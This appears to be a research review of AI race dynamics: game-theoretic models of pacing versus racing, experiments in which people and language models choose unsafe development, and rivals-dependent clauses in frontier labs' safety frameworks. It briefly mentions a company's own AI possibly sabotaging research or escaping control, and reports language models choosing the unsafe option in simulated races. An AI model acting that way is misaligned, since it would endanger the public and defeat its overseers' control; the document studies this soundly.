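| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Both continue at half speed |

The chance of a disaster is 7 per cent over the first eight months and zero after that. If both firms raced instead, it would reach 42 per cent within five years and keep rising towards 100 per cent.

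For the leader, this path is worth 35.5 months of its current profit, compared with 34.5 months for racing from the start. If the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing after drawing level, the leader has to start racing again and gets only 33.2 months. Pausing is therefore more profitable for the leader than racing from the start only if the follower also stops racing once it has drawn level.

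A pause can also come too late. If the two firms were tied more than 6.2 points above the threshold, they would have to wait over a year for it to catch up, while the danger continued and their profits did not grow. At that distance both do better by racing, although they would have paced if they had started closer.

### Why low risk sustains racing

Suppose both firms are level with the threshold and the risk above it is a constant *λ*. If they race together, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. If they pace together, profits grow at only *g* times that rate. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth rate but exposes the firms to the risk *λ*. When *λ* is smaller than the extra growth, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, even if both are certain to keep pacing. Permanent pacing then cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by racing,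 whatever the other did.

A leader that slows down gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, if its rival always races, because the rival does not slow in return. The difference between the two amounts, (1 − *g*)*β*, is the growth the leader keeps when the rival also slows down.

| Risk above the threshold | In the illustration | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5% a month | Equilibrium | No permanent pacing |
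| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5% to 1% a month | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| More than (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1% a month | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In the middle row, the firms play the second game described at the start of this account, in which each wants to be careful if the other is. In the bottom row, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. If the risk rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant risk at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising risk.

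A moderately dangerous technology can therefore do more damage than a very dangerous one. With a risk of 0.4 per cent a month, the firms in the illustration race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 38 per cent. With a risk of 1.1 per cent a month, they can pace along the threshold and face no risk. This result assumes that both firms know the true risk and the position of the threshold, which real developers dispute. A firm that believed the risk was 0.4 per cent when it was 1.1 per cent would race.

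"Low" risk also means low from the firms' point of view. A risk that is small compared with their profits could be far too high for the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses, which is the aim of liability.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that keeps level with a fast-rising threshold gives up little growth. If *g* were 0.9 in the illustration, racing would stop being an equilibrium at any risk above 0.2 per cent a month. But when risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, racing can still be an equilibrium if the slope is low enough, even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm. Patience also makes pacing more attractive if risk rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers late in a race.

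If firms remember past behavior, each can promise to pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after any breach. As long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to mutual racing, so it does not extend pacing to lower risks. Memory also lets sufficiently patient firms cooperate by taking turns to race, which can earn them more than pacing but risks disaster.

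### What hidden capabilities do to pacing

So far, each firm has always seen its rival's capability. But real companies often have stronger AI systems in-house than the ones they sell. In a second version of the model, each firm keeps a new system secret for a fixed *L* months before releasing it, and the system produces profit and risk only after release.

A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can now race unseen for *L* months and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* points. The rival races too once it notices, but it cannot catch up. Pacing still fails at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it survives any lag when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. When the hazard always stays between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

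In the illustration, the longest tolerable lag under the paper's formula is 61 months if the risk is 0.9 per cent a month, but only 9 months if the risk is 0.6 per cent. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer) and name the evaluation organisation METR as an example. Such an evaluator would shorten the lag without requiring an early release. However, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so disclosure makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it. The model also treats unreleased systems as harmless, so it omits accidents inside a company, which would be another reason to let an evaluator in.

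### When knowing about a rival is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh reached the opposite result, although in both models firms learn about capability and not about precautions. The results differ because of what firms can do with that information.

In the older model, a team learns its position in the race and then makes a single choice. If the leader learns that another team is close behind, it cuts its safety to stay ahead, and nobody can respond. In the newer model, a firm can respond to what it sees. Information then discourages a breach, because the other firm will notice and start racing.

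The payoffs also differ. In the older race, a team that narrowly loses gets none of the winner's prize, so a small gap is alarming. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and there is no finish line, so a leader that lets its rival catch up loses only the extra profits from being ahead.

The two papers also make different assumptions about what competitors know. Teams in the older model may not know how capable they or their rivals are at the start, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the starting position exactly and secrecy conceals only what happens later. Their result therefore does not show whether uncertainty about who is ahead can keep a race from intensifying.

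*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, reaches a more mixed conclusion about transparency. In that model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. If each learns this too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

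In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the simplest case, two rational firms would both like to stop immediately. They always race to disaster if trust is low, and are very unlikely to race forever if it is high. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and faster detection of a rival's stop can at first make things worse. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped would rather wait for that news than stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

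This problem is probably smaller when firms can reverse a slowdown, as they can in the September model. A firm that slows first and sees that the other has not followed can speed up again, having lost some ground but not the race. A pause with a review date should therefore be easier to start than a permanent halt.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan's model of the takeoff period, published in November 2026, divides the pressure to race into three parts. The hurdle at which three racing labs stop slowing down, 8.3 per cent a month, is the sum of

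*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The first term is discounting. The second is the externality. Each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds, so a month of delay must reduce total risk three times as much to make up for the discounting. The third is the contest for the commercial prize. In Gan's main example, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the prize is half of everything at stake for the labs.

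| Part of the hurdle, per month | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Risk imposed on the other labs | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5% | about 1.0% |
| Total | 8.3% | 1.7% |

In the main example, the contest accounts for 94 per cent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the 0.25 per cent that would apply under a common rule. Gan inferred this share instead of measuring the contest directly. Gan fitted the model so that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research, then attributed to the contest whatever pressure remained after subtracting the first two parts. If labs also race because they doubt the danger or want to beat another country, that pressure is included in the contest. Gan acknowledges that the 94 per cent depends largely on the target chosen for capability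 research.

The contest's share of the resulting danger is even less certain. At a 75 per cent risk, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. If the labs already count all the risk they add, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent, which makes the average 65 per cent. At a 25 per cent risk, these figures are 69, 20 and 44 per cent, so the externality is the larger cause on average.

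The calculation fails if the risk is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the externality would then push labs past the assumed level of research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but those are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier. The calculation also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Each month then contains so many dangers that hurrying through them has a safety benefit of its own, and no strength of contest makes labs settle on the assumed level of research.

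The contest between labs matters for policy because a safety requirement does not end it. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs put all the rest into capability research. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also set the labs' speed.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would work better in the model than any safety requirement. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would take the full risk into account and choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Such publication goes much further than showing an evaluator an unreleased AI system, because it gives rivals the means to build one. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that publication also helps foreign competitors.

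Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing while labs delay capabilities, as do Fudenberg and Koh. Gan calculates that if the labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to danger for longer, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would produce one. Without that growth in knowledge, the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model would stop rising. Firms could still avoid all risk by stopping there, but they could never safely go further. In both models, safety research also continues at its own pace during a pause, but in practice much of it may depend on studying the newest systems.

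The two papers disagree about whether companies could pace themselves voluntarily. Gan concludes that a pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But in Gan's model each lab chooses one level of research for the entire takeoff, so the others cannot respond if it breaks the pledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when one firm breaks away, its rival soon starts racing too, and losing the rival's restraint can outweigh the head start. Real companies react to each other, which favours the more hopeful result. But there are more than two of them, and each would have to detect a breach before the offender's lead became too valuable to give up.

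## Experiments in which people and language models race

The models described so far assume that developers work out their best move and make it. For a 2026 study, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play a small AI race and recorded their choices. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for online studies, and 340 finished. About 44 per cent came from South Africa. Everyone got £2 for roughly 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices. Participants had to pass a test on the rules before a computer paired each of them with a stranger they could not talk to.

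### The rules of the race

Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose at the same time whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moves the company forward by 1.0 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Both players then see the two choices, each company's progress and the risk it has built up. After the fifth round and every later one, the race ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied companies get 50 each.

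The companies also earn a few points each round. If both are safe, each gets 1 point, and if both are unsafe, each gets 2. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6.

Being unsafe costs a company something only if it wins or ties. It may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, prize included. The probability of a setback is

*q* = *M* × *u*/*T*

where *u* is the number of rounds in which the company was unsafe, *T* is the total number of rounds, and *M* is a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, fixed for each pair. A company that loses the race keeps its round payments, however reckless it was.

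Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, and company A is always safe while company B is always unsafe. A finishes at 9.0 steps and B at 13.5, so B wins and has 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points at stake. If the maximum risk is 10 per cent, B keeps those points nine times in ten and earns 109.4 on average. If it is 60 per cent, B earns 48.6 on average. A gets 5.4 either way. The table gives a company's average earnings for each combination.

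| Choices throughout a nine-round race | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent there is hardly a dilemma, because two unsafe companies earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 per cent the players are in an assurance game, and a player can expect to earn more by being safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will be safe too. At 90 per cent, that threshold falls to 3 per cent.

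But players could switch between safe and unsafe choices. Against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. Over nine rounds at the 90 per cent level, that choice carries a 10 per cent risk and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie. The player who makes slightly more unsafe choices than the other wins the prize, much as in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues.

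### What people did

From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time at the lowest risk level and 56 per cent at each of the other two. The data supported neither of Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions, which were that people would be more careful at 90 per cent risk than at 60 and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

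The 10 per cent level was added later. Unsafe play was about a third of a standard deviation higher there than at the other levels, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Over two thirds of the people at that level were South African, compared with under a quarter at 60 per cent, and the difference is no longer clear after adjusting for nationality, age and sex. It is therefore doubtful that even a ninefold increase in the maximum penalty made people more careful.

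The strongest pattern was that players tended to match their rival's previous choice. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. A player who was unsafe half the time after a safe choice would therefore be unsafe about 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe one. Some of this may come from differences between pairs. For players who had just been safe themselves, the odds were 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice in one analysis, but only 1.3 times as high in a similar analysis that gave each pair its own baseline.

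Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind makes people take more risk, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But when the player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, each step behind lowered the odds by about 16 per cent. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead made, if anything, slightly more unsafe choices. The effect of position is hard to study here because unsafe choices put players ahead, so people who like to gamble tend to be in the lead.

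Players who opened with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. Domingos and Han looked for all of these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and the patterns explain only a small part of people's choices. The finding that players answered each other's choices in kind is the most believable, since people do the same in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

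### Four strategies that compete for followers

To explain the results, Domingos and Han built a model of a population in which members race in pairs and imitate those who earn more. There are four strategies. One is always safe and one is always unsafe. A cautious copier starts safe and then repeats whatever its rival did in the previous round. An aggressive copier starts unsafe and then does the same. A member with strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

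1/(1 + exp[−*β*(*f*A − *f*B)])

where *f*A and *f*B are the strategies' average earnings and *β* is how strongly earnings influence imitation. Now and then a member picks a strategy at random.

If imitation is strong and random switching is rare, most members of the modelled population end up always choosing the unsafe option when the risk is 10 per cent, become aggressive copiers at 60 per cent and become cautious copiers at 90 per cent. The model then predicts that nearly every choice will be unsafe at the two lower risk levels and almost none at the highest. People's actual choices were very different. To improve the fit, Domingos and Han raised the rate of random switching, which represents human error and pulls all the predictions towards the middle. The model then correctly predicts more unsafe choices at low risk than at high risk, but much of the fit comes from the added noise.

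The always-safe strategy never lasts in this population, because an aggressive copier beats it by half a step. Cautious copiers do well at 90 per cent because they avoid the setback when they face a rival that is always unsafe. A cautious copier falls half a step behind such a rival in the first round and stays there, which earns it 16.6 points over nine rounds. It would earn 6.8 if it matched the rival from the start. Falling behind would not protect it if a disaster hit everyone.

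### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. The last column of the table shows what best predicted a player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of the next choice |
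|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk level |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Risk level |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk level |

GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous move. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its overall rate of a third implies that it also acted safely at 60 per cent. Acting unsafely only at 10 per cent is the best joint policy for two companies that always do the same thing, as copies of one model tend to. The Gemini models also became more careful as the risk rose, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite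 still acted unsafely 70 per cent of the time at the highest level.

Each model also played more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records by similarity and found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. This is partly to be expected, because there were more human records and they came from 340 people, whereas sixty games by one model are more like one person playing sixty times. But the uniformity could matter if many companies took advice from the same model, because they might all speed up or slow down together.

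Instructions strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues told some models where their company's executive stood on a six-level scale of attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A company's instructions to an AI adviser could therefore matter more than its choice of model.

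It is unclear how well the seven models understood the race. The study's main test of understanding used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Five of the seven models belong to their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems.

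### Adding more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Unsafe choices | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily safer or less safe as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe with three companies than with two, but the two-company races came from a separate set of runs, so the third company may not be the reason.

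The payoffs also change with the number of companies. In each round, an unsafe company gets 6/*D* points and a safe one gets 4/*D* − 1, where *D* is the number of safe companies plus 1.5 times the number of unsafe ones. If all the companies are safe, two earn 1 point each, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 each. These races therefore cannot show whether a third competitor makes a race more dangerous, a question to which the theoretical models give conflicting answers.

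GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind. It made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when it led or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent of the time when it was last. When instructed to be bold, it made unsafe choices more often in the lead than in last place, probably because the companies that had been most unsafe were now in the lead.

### From players to companies

A person who might win £2 is a poor model of a company that might win or lose billions. The players also did not have to answer to a board or investors, who might restrain a company or push it on. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, had 236 students play one round of a prisoner's dilemma, alone or as members of three-person groups. Lone players made the competitive choice about 15 per cent of the time. Group members made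 it 26 per cent of the time if their choice stayed private, and 50 per cent if they expected to discuss it with their own group afterwards. If executives feel the same pressure from their own side, a game between individuals understates how hard companies race.

Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, again found that groups were more competitive than individuals, and that players with more power over the payoffs competed harder than those with less. The second finding fits poorly with the idea that the company in last place is the one to worry about, although having power over payoffs is not the same as leading a race.

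*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes 43 role-playing games in which players could negotiate. The organisers recalled that companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, and deception was common even after an agreement. These are the impressions of three organisers, which are weaker evidence than counts of players' choices, but they suggest that negotiation alone does not end a race.

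Talking helps more when a disaster would hit everyone. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) gave groups of students ten rounds to pay enough into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. Some groups could also exchange anonymous answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to succeed. Exchanging answers raised the success rate from just over 50 per cent to over 90 per cent in groups of three, and from about 10 to about 20 per cent in groups of eleven. Communication may therefore help a few leading developers more than a crowded industry.

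Those students knew exactly how much they had to pay. Nobody knows how far AI can advance before it becomes dangerous, and that kind of uncertainty is very damaging to cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players could first announce what they meant to contribute. Eight in ten groups avoided disaster when they knew that it would take 150 contributions. Four in ten did when the number could be anything from 145 to 155, and none did when it could be anything from 140 to 160. In their own experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues narrowed the range halfway through, which improved cooperation, but not reliably enough to prevent disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pace themselves partly because they know where the safety threshold is.

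### Making an unsafe lead worth less

Domingos and Han recommend monitoring, credible commitments and other measures that would stop companies from matching each other's unsafe behaviour. Their experiment tested none of these, since every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules. It also gives a reason to doubt that monitoring is enough, because players saw everything their rival did and still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Seeing a rival's choices can reassure a careful player, but it also lets that player retaliate against unsafe ones.

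The payoffs suggest that a smaller gap between winning and losing would help more. When the winner takes the whole prize, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival gains about 40 points over nine rounds at the 90 per cent level and 44 at the 60 per cent level. If the winner got 55 points and the runner-up 45, the gain would disappear at 90 per cent and shrink to 2 points at 60. A regulator cannot divide a market this way, but if a developer skipped required tests, it could delay the release of the model by at least as long as the tests would have taken, so that the developer saved no time.

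## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to match their rival's last choice. Three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have built something similar into their safety policies. Each publishes a safety framework that lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Under all three frameworks, how much protection the company provides can depend on what its competitors do.

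A safety framework commits a company to take certain steps if tests show that a model has reached a set threshold. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets a threshold called High. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches it if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training make known weapons. OpenAI looks for this ability with automated tests and, where it wants more evidence, with slower studies such as laboratory trials. If the model has the ability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen reaches a higher threshold, called Critical. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

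METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of these policies to METR's own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. The policies took their common form from the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul later that month. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. METR later counted twelve published policies.

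The Seoul text contained no exception for a company whose rivals continued anyway. In the assurance game, a developer that keeps such a promise while its rival is careless gets the worst payoff.

### How each company treats a careless rival

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in a capability area if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support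 that claim.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already create when it makes ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to say publicly when this changes the decision.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The first version, of 19 September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The main promise was still firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*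 (2025), version 2.2 of 14 May 2025, commits the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists. One lists the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, and the other lists more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that some of these recommendations used to be commitments that Anthropic made alone.

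Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest, dated 8 July 2026, keeps the two lists. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and its reason is a coordination problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

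The policy also makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or those that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
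| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay as needed until it does |
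| A competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first commitment resembles the leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile. But the firms in that profile keep pacing once they are level, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead, unless its competitors are careful enough for the second commitment to apply. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, that it may also consider pausing in other situations, but it is not obliged to.

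Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 4 February 2025, warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the company considers rivals in its routine assessment of each model and has no separate exception for careless ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that if similarly capable models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company may also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if that security matches what others apply to similar models. For a model that can fully automate AI research, it recommends very strong security but insists that the whole field must adopt it.

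### A dangerous release, under each policy

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help people with basic training make a known biological weapon, and the model's safeguards are easy to get around. Suppose also that each of the three companies has an unreleased model with the same ability.

| Company | What it may do | Who decides | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weaken its safeguards, if they stay stronger than the rival's and the change adds no meaningful risk | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group and with oversight from a board committee | That it has made the change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
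| Anthropic | Release the model with at least its existing protections, and cite the rival's model to justify going ahead even if the industry's total risk is high | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role | A risk report with the comparison, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
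| Google DeepMind | Treat the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept weaker ones of its own | An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name | No announcement that the rival affected the decision |

(The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.)

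In this case, the rival's release makes the least difference to Anthropic, which has promised to maintain its protections against known biological weapons regardless. These protections include programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and continual testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. If the model had reached what Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It also aims to inform governments about any such model that poses a serious risk the company has not dealt with.

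Anthropic's policy changes for models that could stand in for the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon. It recommends that the industry protect such models well enough to stop even well-funded attackers from reliably misusing or stealing them. Acting alone, Anthropic promises only to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, extend them to more uses, and advise policymakers. The added protection is therefore largely a recommendation, even though the danger is greatest at this level.

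### The case for these clauses and the case against

All three companies rely on marginal risk, the risk that their own model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist group can get everything it needs from a rival's model, a careful company prevents nothing by refusing the same requests. Its filters will also sometimes block legitimate biologists, who may take their work to the rival. The company then loses money and influence without making anyone safer. Varian's weakest-link case, in which effort beyond that of the least careful party is wasted, leads to the same conclusion.

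The weakest-link case applies only if the second unprotected model gives attackers nothing new. In practice, it might help those who failed with the first, and it would remain available if a government forced the first offline. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year, and each additional one adds a percentage point. A company releasing an additional model could fairly call its contribution small, but if five more companies released models for that reason, the chance would rise to 15 per cent.

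OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits how far its safeguards can fall, but it ties that limit to the least careful company. If three developers' safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a newcomer's rate 2, a rule of this kind could let all three drop to 3. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the line about adjusting requirements when OpenAI published its framework.

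The argument from marginal risk is most convincing for misuse, where attackers can choose among models. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If a company's own AI might sabotage its research or escape its control, a rival's equally dangerous system does not reduce the harm. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference by listing rivals' safeguards as a factor in judging the risk of misuse, but not in judging whether a model might act against its operators. OpenAI's exception covers AI self-improvement as well as biological and cyber weapons, and including self-improvement seems hard to justify by marginal risk.

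### Promises that raise the standard

A company could also use a conditional promise to raise its rivals' safety standards, by committing to take a precaution if they do. If company A knows that company B will match whatever A does, A can choose for both to be careful rather than for both to cut corners, without having to guess B's intentions. This requires that B can see what A has done and respond to it.

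The condition in Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is hard to meet because it requires evidence that all of them are careful. If four competitors are all careful and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being able to prove it, the chance that all four can is only 66 per cent. And if every company copied the promise as written, each could wait for the others to go first. A joint agreement could avoid this by making everyone's duties begin on the same day, once enough companies had signed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes related shared standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes them as requiring safeguards before each increase in capability.

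Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI cannot weaken its safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless. Anthropic's main promises about competitors apply only when it has clear or strong evidence, so uncertainty leaves it free to proceed, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. Better verification would therefore make Anthropic's promises bind more often, but it could also make it easier for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

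Anyone with an account can do some of the necessary checks, such as testing how readily a released model helps with a dangerous request. But outsiders need inside access to verify how well a company guards its model against theft, what it has not released, or whether it has really paused a training run.

The companies would also need to agree on what they are measuring. Anthropic's policy now asks for "strong arguments" about safety instead of listing most of the required controls in advance. This is more flexible, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026) calls for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents.

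### Whether companies keep to their frameworks

Anthropic has agreed to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. Outside experts must also examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request further reviews, a power it gained in version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it decides that a model warrants them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review from 2026, welcomes that version's stronger security standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". This criticism concerns the written policy, not whether Google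 DeepMind follows it.

OpenAI faced a test of its promise in August 2026, when it determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also suspended many Astra projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold.

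The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so these steps at least partly honoured the promise. But the details come from OpenAI, which also decides what counts as adequate. There is also a dispute about who inside the company does this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

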